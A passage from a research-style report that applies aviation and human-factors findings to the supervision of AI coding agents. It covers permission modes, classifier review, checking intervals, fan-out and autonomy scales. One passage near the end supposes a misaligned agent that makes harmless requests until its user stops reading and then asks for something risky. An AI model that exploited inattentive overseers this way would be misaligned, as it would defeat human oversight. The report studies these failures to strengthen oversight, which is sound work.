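The most direct remedy is fewer modes. The 737-300's system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, but recognised that customers want different features and that different modes may be more efficient in different conditions. Pilots in their study partly solved the problem by sticking to a few familiar modes, which works until an unusual situation requires one they don't know well.

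Manufacturers can also make displays clearer. After Strasbourg, the A320's window began to show a rate of descent as −3300, which is much harder to mistake for −3.3. The Commission of Investigation had asked for an unambiguous display because it thought crews might fail to cross-check each other however well they were trained. But a clearer display helps only if pilots look at it, and the 747-400 pilots in the eye-tracking study frequently failed to notice automatic mode changes.

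Training can start sooner than a redesign, which takes decades to reach most aircraft in service. French authorities warned airlines about the two A320 modes within a month of the crash. But Mumaw found that courses taught pilots which buttons to press, and pilots had to learn on the job when and why to use each mode. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, experienced pilots were less prone to some errors. Only two of the 14 forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with five of the six trainees. However, the two groups differed substantially on only three of the scenario's tasks, so flying experience had not closed many of the gaps.

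Another approach is to detect the dangerous results of a misreading. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, whether or not the crew understands why. The FAA reports that large US airliners flew into the ground while under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when such systems were being installed. From 1979 to the end of the 1980s, there were three such accidents in total. Other safety measures may have contributed to the decline, and most of these accidents didn't involve mode confusion. Air Inter decided against the system after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. By 1992 it was buying improved versions but had not yet fitted them to its A320s.

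### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents have modes too. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by the AI company Anthropic, its agent Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command by default. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews risky kinds of action and blocks those it labels dangerous. Users can also bypass the checks altogether. Separately, they can store allow-rules, which let certain commands run without a prompt.

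Suppose the agent wants to run a Python script that deletes old log files. What happens depends on both the mode and the stored rules:

| Mode | Stored rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | None | The agent asks the user |
| Manual approval | Allow all Python commands | The script runs without a prompt or a check |
| Auto mode | Allow all Python commands | The rule doesn't apply, so the classifier reviews the script |
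| Checks bypassed | Any | The script runs without a prompt or a check |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode suspends broad permission rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because a Python command can do almost anything. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a program that tidies up code. The broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

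A user might therefore leave auto mode before delicate work to approve every command personally. But if that user set a rule months ago allowing all Python commands, leaving auto mode removes the classifier and restores that rule, so Python scripts run with no review. This resembles the Bangalore crash, where a deliberate input also had an unintended effect.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Five per cent allowed any such command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad. These figures don't show how many users had forgotten or misunderstood their rules.

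Claude Code also automatically changes how it handles permissions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a user interface. This change is much easier to notice than an autopilot's, because a prompt appears and the agent waits. Someone who left it working overnight may be annoyed to find it waiting for approval, but nothing dangerous will have happened while it waited.

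Silent changes are more worrying. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, and notified users who hadn't chosen a default. Anthropic's tests suggest that auto mode's classifier catches more dangerous commands than users do, so the change may well make sessions safer. But a user who missed the notice might assume that the agent has done nothing risky because it hasn't asked for permission.

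Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found similar obscurity when they tried five commercial agents. Some asked the user about certain actions and appeared to leave others to an automatic reviewer, but the researchers could only infer the reviewer's role from the agents' behaviour.

### Do users know which permissions are in force?

No published study appears to have tested this. The closest is *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what the agents did out of view. But the researchers didn't check participants' reported understanding against the permissions actually in force. When Sarter and Woods tested pilots in a simulator, they found more gaps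 in understanding than their survey had led them to expect, and some pilots said they had never realised what they didn't know.

A developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) was alarmed to realise, in the middle of a session, that the agent could run scripts on his computer. This is a single account, so it can't show how often operators discover what an agent can do only after it has started work.

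The aviation research therefore predicts mode confusion among users of coding agents. Researchers could test this with Endsley's method by pausing real sessions, asking users whether particular commands would run, trigger a prompt or go to a classifier, and then comparing the answers with the settings. If the older findings apply to coding agents, users will make more mistakes about rules they stored long ago than about a mode they have just selected, and the most mistakes when a change of mode has silently restored one of those rules.

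## How often should a supervisor check, and how many machines can one person supervise?

Unless an alarm sounds, a supervisor has to look at a machine to find out that it is in the wrong mode or has made some other mistake, and each look takes time from other work. In the 1960s, engineers began calculating how often looking is worthwhile, and later researchers used similar reasoning to estimate how many machines one person can supervise.

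### Watching six dials

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, started from the idea that people look at an instrument to reduce their uncertainty about it. This uncertainty grows after each look because the needle moves and the observer gradually forgets the reading.

According to a theorem from communication engineering, if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. A supervisor therefore needs to look twice as often at a dial that changes twice as fast.

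In one of their experiments, observers watched six dials and pressed a switch whenever a needle passed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. These are the averages for two observers:

| Highest frequency (cycles per second) | Looks per second, predicted | Looks per second, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
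| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The observers looked at the fast dials about as often as predicted, but they looked at the slowest one more than four times as often as predicted. Senders and colleagues attributed the extra looks to forgetting. The observed figures include an estimate of repeated looks at the same dial, because these couldn't be told apart on film.

Each look lasted about a third of a second and the observers made nearly three per second, so watching the six dials took up practically all their time. A designer can calculate this workload in advance by multiplying the number of looks each dial needs by the length of each look, then adding the times for all the dials. If the total is more than the time available, the panel is too much for one person.

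Senders and colleagues also recognised that most operators don't need to reconstruct a signal, only to know whether it is about to leave its safe range. The best time for the next look therefore depends on the last reading. The closer that reading is to the limit, the sooner the operator should look again. Similarly, a coding agent that has just started changing a live database needs checking sooner than one still reading files.

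### What a look costs

In 1970 Sheridan added costs and benefits to the problem. His supervisor reads the state of a process, sets the controls as well as that reading allows, and leaves them alone until the next reading. As the reading gets older, the settings fit the process less well. More frequent readings keep them up to date, but each reading has a cost. In symbols, the supervisor's problem amounts to choosing the interval T that maximises

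V(T) = E over x₀ of { max over u of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ E[v(xₜ, u) | x₀] dt } − c/T,

where x₀ is the reading, u the control setting, xₜ the state of the process t hours later, v the value of having that setting in that state, E an average over what might happen, and c the cost of a reading. The supervisor has to choose T before knowing what the reading will be, so the formula averages over all possible readings. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis.

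Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the best strategy on a task of this kind. Participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and were penalized both for each sample they took and for error. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when those were best. This agrees with the extra looks at slow dials. However, participants in both experiments were concentrating on the monitoring, and automation complacency shows up mainly when people have other work.

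Sheridan's formula needs a full description of the process, which a person supervising an AI agent rarely has. The following rule is a simplification that leaves out the control settings and keeps only the trade-off. Suppose a look costs c, faults arise at an average rate r per hour, and each fault costs k for every hour that it goes undetected. With a look every T hours, looking costs c/T per hour. A fault goes undetected for T/2 hours on average, so faults cost rkT/2 per hour. The total is

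c/T + rkT/2.

Setting the derivative, −c/T² + rk/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(rk)).

Suppose a developer needs one minute to check an agent, the agent goes wrong once in ten hours, and each hour the error goes unnoticed adds an hour of repair work. Then c is 1 minute, r is 0.1 per hour and k is 60 minutes per hour, so T is √(2/6) hours, or about 35 minutes. At that interval, checking and repair together take about 3.5 minutes per hour. Checking every five minutes would raise the total to more than 12 minutes per hour.

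The developer doesn't need to check exactly every 35 minutes, because an interval half or twice as long raises the total by only a quarter. Because of the square root, an agent has to become four times as reliable before the developer should wait twice as long.

The rule assumes that every look reveals the fault, but the research on rare errors gives good reason to doubt this. If a look catches an existing fault with probability q, the fault goes undetected for an average of T(1/q − 1/2). If q is one half, the best interval in the example falls from 35 minutes to 20. Faults will go undetected for longer than this formula predicts if the developer keeps overlooking the same mistake for the same reason.

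### When the harm is immediate

Now suppose that each fault does irreversible harm H the moment it occurs, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database. The cost per hour becomes

c/T + rH.

The harm no longer depends on T, so checking more often takes time without reducing the harm. Only a measure in place before the deletion can help, such as a backup, a limit on what the agent can access or an approval requirement.

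Reviewing an agent's requests for approval also takes time. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests an hour, each takes half a minute to read, one harmful request comes along every 1,000 hours, and the user would refuse half of the harmful ones. Reading every request takes 10 minutes an hour and prevents one harmful action every 2,000 hours, so the user spends about 333 hours reading for each harmful action prevented. If the agent asks only about the one action an hour that could do lasting damage, the reading time falls to about 17 hours, and the user may also read more carefully.

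Some faults fall between these cases. If an agent schedules a deletion for ten minutes later, a user who checks every ten minutes will look in time to stop it, provided they notice the mistake.

### Fan-out

A person who doesn't have to watch one machine constantly can use the time to supervise others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. They calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again:

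fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 24 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of a person's attention, the fan-out is 5, because the person can give four other robots 6 minutes each before the first needs help again.

But someone who returns to a robot after attending to four others has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If this adds 3 minutes to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 24/9 + 1, or about 3.7. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They expect it to take longer when there are more robots.

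Neglect time and interaction time also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then work alone for a long time. If the instructions take long enough to write, the person gains nothing. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but this helps only if the job benefits from slowness.

Trust also matters because users who doubt a robot step in before it needs them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can really work alone from the time a person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. According to the paper's model, the less accurate the person's estimate, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robots would allow.

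### Machines that wait

The basic formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, in a neat rotation. In practice two may need it at once, or one may need it without the person noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

In one experiment, 12 participants, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. On average, an interaction took 81.5 seconds and a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue for attention. Delays from poor situation awareness, when a participant failed to notice that a drone needed help, were much longer, averaging 263.7 seconds.

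Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent under high workload, depending on how much the software helped. The estimate fell by 36 per cent even when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The most harmful software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

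Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula also counts a drone's waiting time as the operator's time, although the operator may be helping another drone meanwhile. It is better to calculate the person's workload and the machines' delays separately, as queueing theory allows. Senders and colleagues had already suggested applying queueing theory to attention, and *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies it to teams of pilots who share a larger number of aircraft.

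The table below applies a standard queueing model to the earlier example. Each machine works alone for an average of 24 minutes and then needs an average of 9 minutes of attention, but both times now vary randomly. The person notices every request immediately and handles them one at a time.

| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Average number working alone |
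|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | None | 0.7 |
| 2 | 51% | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 |
| 3 | 70% | 5.8 minutes | 1.9 |
| 4 | 83% | 10 minutes | 2.2 |
| 5 | 92% | 16 minutes | 2.4 |

The fifth machine adds little except waiting time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is three machines, although the fan-out formula gives 3.7, or 5 if it leaves out the time spent regaining context.

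### Several AI agents at once

Figures on how long AI agents work alone vary widely. Latent Space, a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's finding that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it. The Decoder, a news site, reports from the same data that the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

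These figures predate auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. It also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Anthropic chose the customers in the article to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

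Forecasts based on task length can mislead here. The evaluator METR had estimated that a Claude model could do tasks that would take a person almost five hours, but the agent may run for a different length of time.

If an agent's turn lasts 45 seconds and the user takes a minute to read the result and reply, fan-out is 1.75, so even two agents would keep the user fully occupied. With a seven-hour run and an hour of review, fan-out is 8. The one-minute and one-hour interaction times are guesses. If an agent works nine times longer but produces nine times as much to review, neglect time and interaction time grow together and fan-out stays the same. Removing permission prompts therefore raises fan-out only if review time grows by a smaller factor than run time.

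Automated tests can let a supervisor intervene less often. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and gave it reference results to test against. Of 15 documented problems, the agent resolved 10 by itself. The physicist's knowledge sped up two more, and three needed human judgement. If those 10 would otherwise have needed the physicist, the tests tripled the average time between interventions. But the tests can't detect mistakes they don't cover.

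People who run many agents report mixed results. In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes building a system in 78 hours with seven agents and 20 to 24 hours of his own time. One of the seven coordinated the others, so he wasn't supervising seven machines separately. In *Week 37*, Snijder (2026) describes running six agents and losing track of what he was doing. Some had been editing the same working copy of the code, which violates the fan-out formula's assumption that the machines are independent. He now runs at most two. Giving each session a name and a colour cut the time he needed to switch from half a minute to about a second.

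In a study with 16 participants, users of *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for supervising parallel coding agents, completed more tickets, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. They did not feel significantly more in control, and some felt less familiar with the code once the software tracked the agents for them. A tool can therefore help someone run more agents without making that person more prepared to take over.

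The software's limits are much higher. A Claude Code workflow can run 16 agents at once by default, and a setting raises this to 256, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The user receives only the workflow's final answer, so the whole workflow counts as one machine when measuring fan-out. The user interacts less often but sees less of the work behind each result.

### What nobody has measured

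Nobody appears to have published neglect times for AI agents, in Olsen and Goodrich's sense. Turn length measures how long an agent ran before it stopped, but the agent may have gone wrong long before then or not gone wrong at all. Interaction times also appear to be unpublished, including the time a developer needs to regain context before giving a useful answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but this doesn't show how many sessions they run at once or how much attention each one needs.

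Applying the checking rule requires knowing how often agents make consequential mistakes in ordinary use, how quickly the damage from a mistake grows, and how often a brief look reveals the mistake. These probably differ so much between tasks that a single average would be of little use. The 70 per cent limit on busy time comes from other kinds of supervision, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who supervise coding agents.

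Session logs could supply some of these numbers, since they can record when an agent stops and when its user replies. But someone has to review the finished work to find out when an agent first went wrong.

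## How much of the work on AI agent autonomy repeats this research?

Between November 2023 and August 2026, AI researchers published at least eight scales of autonomy levels, which describe how much an AI system does without its user. Some of these levels closely resemble the levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, yet at least half of the papers cite nothing by Sheridan.

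### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user. They describe five levels, each named after what the user does. To illustrate them, they show the same agent at every level responding to a request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

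| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user must have | Closest levels of 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | The user manages the plan; the agent acts only when called on or approved | 2 to 5 |
| L2 Collaborator | Both edit one plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Either can hand control to the other; both see the progress | No single level |
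| L3 Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | 3 to 5 when it asks; 7 in between |
| L4 Approver | The agent chooses its own datasets, but asks for passwords and confirms the report's format | Approval of consequential actions; conditions that the user can set in advance | 5 for some actions; 7 or 8 for the rest |
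| L5 Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch | 8, with an off switch |

Feng and colleagues don't compare their roles with the 1978 levels, so the last column is approximate. The operator and the observer are the easiest to match. An operator's agent offers options or a single suggestion and then waits. An observer can read a log of what the agent did, which is close to Level 8, where the computer acts and tells the person only if asked. The observer also has an off switch, so this role is below Level 10, where the computer ignores the person.

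The collaborator role (L2) has no counterpart on the 1978 scale because the scale describes one decision at a time. At L2, the agent may be summarising articles at Level 7 while the user analyses data at Level 1, and both levels change when one takes over the other's task. Sheridan's separate ideas of sharing and trading control describe this arrangement better than the scale does.

The approver level (L4) combines two arrangements that the 1978 scale keeps separate. Suppose the agent that deletes old log files works at L4. It may ask before deleting anything, but choose which folders to search and how to date the files without telling the user. Another L4 agent may delete ordinary logs without telling the user and ask only about backups. A user therefore can't tell from the L4 label which files an agent could delete without asking.

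None of the roles covers Level 6, at which the machine acts unless the person objects in time, although some agents work this way. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined AutoGen, a popular software framework for building agents. Its strictest setting makes an agent ask a human after every step, but the agent may carry on after a delay if the developer has also set up an automatic reply. Their scoring puts this setting in the lowest grade of autonomy with or without the automatic reply. On the 1978 scale, an agent that waits would be at Level 5 and one that eventually continues would be at Level 6.

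### Certificates and tests

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

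Developers could use certificates to decide which agents to combine. A team of only L1 agents, for instance, would be useless because every agent would be waiting for instructions. Certificates would also be stricter than the driving levels, which a manufacturer assigns without having to measure anything.

However, the tests would examine only the agent. Feng and colleagues suggest that an L3 autonomy case could help show that an agent is safe for high-stakes work, because the agent will consult its user before acting. That argument also requires the user to notice what is wrong and give good advice, and the research on vigilance, complacency and takeover gives many reasons to doubt that users will. To check whether they do, the outside body would have to test the agent with typical users and include a few requests known to be harmful.

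User settings are another difficulty. At L4, the user is an approver but can choose which actions need approval, so a user who chooses very few is close to being an observer. A certificate that states the highest level an agent can reach would have to assume the loosest settings.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator picks a set of tasks and a required success rate, T. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches T, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, a standby user approves or rejects its requests, as at L4. The next round adds the consultation used at L3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The evaluator then assigns a level based on a record of what the user had to do.

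This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement the developer designed in. Suppose the log-deleting agent gets 60 per cent of its tasks right, when T is 90 per cent. It fails the first round and so doesn't count as L5, although it always acts without asking anyone. With a better model and the same permissions, it might pass and become L5.

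A simpler test would be to leave the agent's requests unanswered and see whether it waits, carries on after a delay or never asks at all. A certifier should measure success separately, because an agent that acts alone and is often wrong needs a stricter certificate than one that is usually right.

### Where the scales came from

The papers' reference lists show three routes from earlier work to the new scales.

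Some work on AI agent autonomy borrows from this research and credits it. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) describe six levels: no AI, and AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. They cite a 1978 paper by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks, the four-stage model of 2000 and a 2005 review by Sheridan and Parasuraman. They wanted something different because they consider the older scales "computer-centric", meaning that the scales describe how much control a designer gives up to the computer. That description fits the short list that most people cite, but it fits Sheridan and Verplank's original table less well, because the table had a separate column for the human's functions.

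*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the history from Sheridan and Verplank through the four-stage model and the driving levels to Morris and colleagues, then adopts Feng's five levels. L1 and L2 suggest low risk, L3 and L4 medium risk, and L5 high risk. A high score on any of twelve other dimensions also puts an agent in the high-risk tier. One of these is whether an action can be undone, which Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale left out.

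Other researchers borrowed from the SAE levels for cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted their six levels from them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *OS-MAP* (2025), a test of 416 computer tasks for AI agents, has five levels inspired by them. These papers inherited little from the 1978 research, since the driving levels don't involve suggesting, approving or vetoing. But they did inherit a problem from the driving levels. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "partial autonomy", the person must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. Canellas and Haga objected to the same demand on drivers, because nobody had checked that people could meet it.

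Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from vehicle levels and compares the result with ten levels of robot autonomy that she credits to a 2014 paper by Jenay Beer and colleagues. But the ten names she lists, including "batch processing" and "supervisory control", come from Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scale, so a new paper can use older work while crediting it to someone else.

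The third route is rederivation, or arriving at similar distinctions without citing the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues' framework is the clearest case. Their 44 references include nothing by Sheridan, Parasuraman, Endsley or Bainbridge, and apart from an edition of Aristotle, the oldest dates from 1994. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on recent writing about AI. An agent rises on this scale as its user provides less input and its developers write less of the code that determines what it does.

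*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts Feng's levels for public administration and other regulated work. Like Feng's paper, it doesn't cite any of those four human factors researchers.

| Framework | Date | Levels | What separates them | Older work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | November 2023 | 6 | The AI's role | Sheridan and colleagues (1978), the four-stage model (2000), SAE |
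| Cihon and colleagues | February 2025 | 3 grades on each of 5 attributes | What the agent can do and how people oversee it | SAE; scales for medical robots, aviation and unmanned vehicles |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | April 2025 | 6 | How much the agent can do without the person it works for | SAE; a 2016 review of automation scales |
| Mirsky | June 2025 | 6 | How independently the agent decides | Vehicle levels; Beer and colleagues (2014) |
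| Feng and colleagues | June 2025 | 5 | The user's role | A 2005 book on robots; nothing on levels of automation |
| *OS-MAP* | July 2025 | 5 | How user and agent divide the work | SAE |
| Safin and Balta | May 2026 | 5, plus 5 for agency | The user's role; what the agent can affect | None; adapts Feng |
| Liu and colleagues | July 2026 | 5 | The user's role | Sheridan and Verplank, the four-stage model, SAE; adopts Feng |

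New scales of autonomy keep appearing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for replacing several overlapping frameworks with one, and sets out six levels for scientific research. At Level 3, a person sets the question, and the system chooses experiments, runs them and updates its model. Ferrell and Sheridan divided the work between an operator and a remote arm in much the same way.

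### What a missing citation proves

An author may know the earlier work without citing it, because people cite what they used most recently and essays have limited space. Feng and colleagues say they borrowed their focus on the user from Morris and colleagues, who do cite Sheridan, so the older ideas may have reached them indirectly. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2024 classification of robot autonomy.

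Cihon and colleagues don't cite Sheridan either, but their appendix includes a 2021 scale by Monika Simmler and Ruth Frischknecht. At its upper levels, a human must approve an action, can veto it, is told about it afterwards or has no part in it. These levels correspond closely to Levels 5, 6, 7 and 10 of Sheridan's 1978 scale.

A framework that doesn't cite this research may still contain something new. When people working separately draw the same distinction, that is some evidence that the distinction is useful. For example, Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and L4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly recommended in 2000 that, for high-risk decisions, a computer should only suggest options.

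A paper can also cite the older research without making much use of it. AI researchers have borrowed its scales more readily than its findings about people. Morris and colleagues cite the scales but not Endsley or Bainbridge, who wrote about how people perform. Liu and colleagues credit Sheridan and Verplank, but none of their twelve risk dimensions measures how well the supervisor does the job.

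### New terms and older ones

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving permission prompts without reading them closely, overlaps with automation complacency and with alarm fatigue, in which people ignore alarms after hearing too many false ones. In each case, people learn from a long series of harmless events that looking closely is seldom worth the effort.

Complacency, alarm fatigue and approval fatigue differ in what people do after they stop paying attention. A complacent pilot does nothing and the aircraft flies on, and a nurse who ignores an alarm also does nothing. But a user with approval fatigue has to respond, because the agent is waiting, and the quickest way to get it working again is to approve its request. If the action is harmful, the user has started it, and the log records that a person authorised it. Rates of missed alarms are therefore a poor guide to how often people will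 approve something harmful.

The prevalence effect doesn't depend on tiredness, and a rest would do little for a user who has learned that nearly every request is harmless. The word "fatigue" can therefore also mislead readers into thinking that users need a rest.

Feng and colleagues use the term "rubber stamping", which describes the behaviour but not its cause. The cause may be complacency or automation bias, but the user may also not know enough to judge the request, which neither older term covers.

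*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues that found "prompt gambling", in which some users hesitated to instruct an agent because they didn't know how much it would do in response. This resembles mode confusion because in both cases the user has a poor model of the machine. But these users knew they were unsure, whereas a pilot with mode confusion is confident and wrong. Their uncertainty may make them more cautious, but it also slows them down.

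The new frameworks also define the same terms differently. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which helps when a person calls on it, while in Feng's the consultant is the user. Safin and Balta's observer can intervene, but Feng's can only read the log and shut the agent down.

### What the new frameworks add

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. Sheridan's account of supervisory control has a person at the top and computers below, and barely covers computers that supervise one another.

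This extension makes the framework suitable for teams of agents, but it also makes the labels a weaker guarantee of human oversight. An L4 agent whose user is another agent meets the definition if it asks that user for approval, even though no human has approved anything. A certificate would need to state whether the approver is a person. The findings about tired or complacent people may not apply to an AI approver, which can have weaknesses of its own.

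Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy. The 1978 scale can't express this difference because it takes the machine's task as given.

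Two other groups had already made much the same distinction as Feng and colleagues. Cihon and colleagues scored an agent's impact separately from its oversight, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separated autonomy from "efficacy", meaning how much an agent can change its environment. All three groups made the distinction within five months. They probably did so because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its tools.

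Safin and Balta define a separate scale for agency. At the first level, a model only works with text it is given. At the second it has safe local tools, and at the third it can read outside sources but not change them. At the fourth it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at the fifth it can make ones that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue that developers can't choose the two levels independently in practice, because an agent that people can correct less often should be able to do less damage.

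One of their recommendations is to have the agent write to a draft that someone must confirm before it becomes final. The log-deleting agent could move old files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. This lowers its agency from the fifth level to the fourth without requiring the user to read anything at the time.

Mirsky also asks when an agent should refuse an instruction. She models this refusal on a guide dog that won't lead its owner into traffic. She describes such "intelligent disobedience" at each autonomy level above zero. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner might refuse to continue when a small animal is in its path.

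The 1978 scale has no level for a machine that usually obeys but sometimes refuses for the person's benefit. Aviation has experience with such machines. The Boeing 737's flight management system overrode some pilots' settings to protect the airspeed, which often surprised them. An agent that disobeys should therefore say so at once and explain what it is doing instead.

### What rederivation costs

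Feng and colleagues list open questions for each level. If older research had already answered them, leaving it out would have a real cost.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" asks how to keep users engaged at L4, where they act as approvers, so that their approvals don't become meaningless. The older experiments suggest several starting points. A developer can remove most of the harmless prompts, so that a larger share of the remaining ones deserve attention. Users can practise on examples that contain many harmful requests and learn which ones they missed. An organisation can insert rare test requests to find out whether users still notice harmful ones.

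The same research also suggests that more engagement is not always better. Planning ahead occupied the students in Kaber and Endsley's study and the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's, but it seems to have distracted them from what was happening at the time. Giving more to do to the people who approve an agent's actions may distract them in the same way. None of these studies used permission prompts, so they provide hypotheses and methods but no proven remedy.

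At L3 the question is when an agent should consult its user. The costs and benefits of looking at a machine suggest a rule. Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, q the probability that the user's answer would correct it, L the loss from a wrong choice and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c.

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the user's time and a wrong choice causes an hour of extra work. If the user always gives the right answer, the agent should ask whenever p, the probability that its own choice is wrong, is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. If the user corrects only half of the wrong choices, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Too many questions may make the user less careful, which lowers q, the share of wrong choices the user corrects, and makes each question less useful.

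Knowing p is harder, and older research on people is little help with that. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) placed the agents it tested at L2 of Mirsky's scale. They could send email, run commands and manage files, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, so they couldn't be relied on to ask for help when they should.

Feng and colleagues ask how an L2 agent should respond when its user takes over. Brooks and Sheridan advised making any change of control unmistakable. A coding agent might do this by stopping its edits, confirming that it has stopped, and listing the finished and unfinished changes. Going by the takeover studies, users will also need time to understand the work before they can continue it.

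The framework doesn't specify what should happen at L5 after someone presses the off switch. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that this depends on whether the agent can stop safely. If it can't, the switch should trigger a return to a safe state, for example by reversing a half-finished change to a database.

Feng and colleagues also ask how a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, might exploit the user's inattention to gain more autonomy. It could start with harmless requests and ask for something risky once the user has stopped reading. The experiments on complacency explain why this might work, but in them the researchers simulated accidental failures and chose when they happened. Testing a defence would require an opponent that can choose when to ask and how to word the request.

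## Do people who oversee AI behave as the older evidence predicts?

People who approve an AI agent's actions miss most rare dangers, and many read permission prompts less carefully as they get used to them. Both findings fit the older research. The evidence on whether people also lose skills is contradictory, and several other predictions have not been tested directly. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and the largest experiment comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

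### People miss rare dangers

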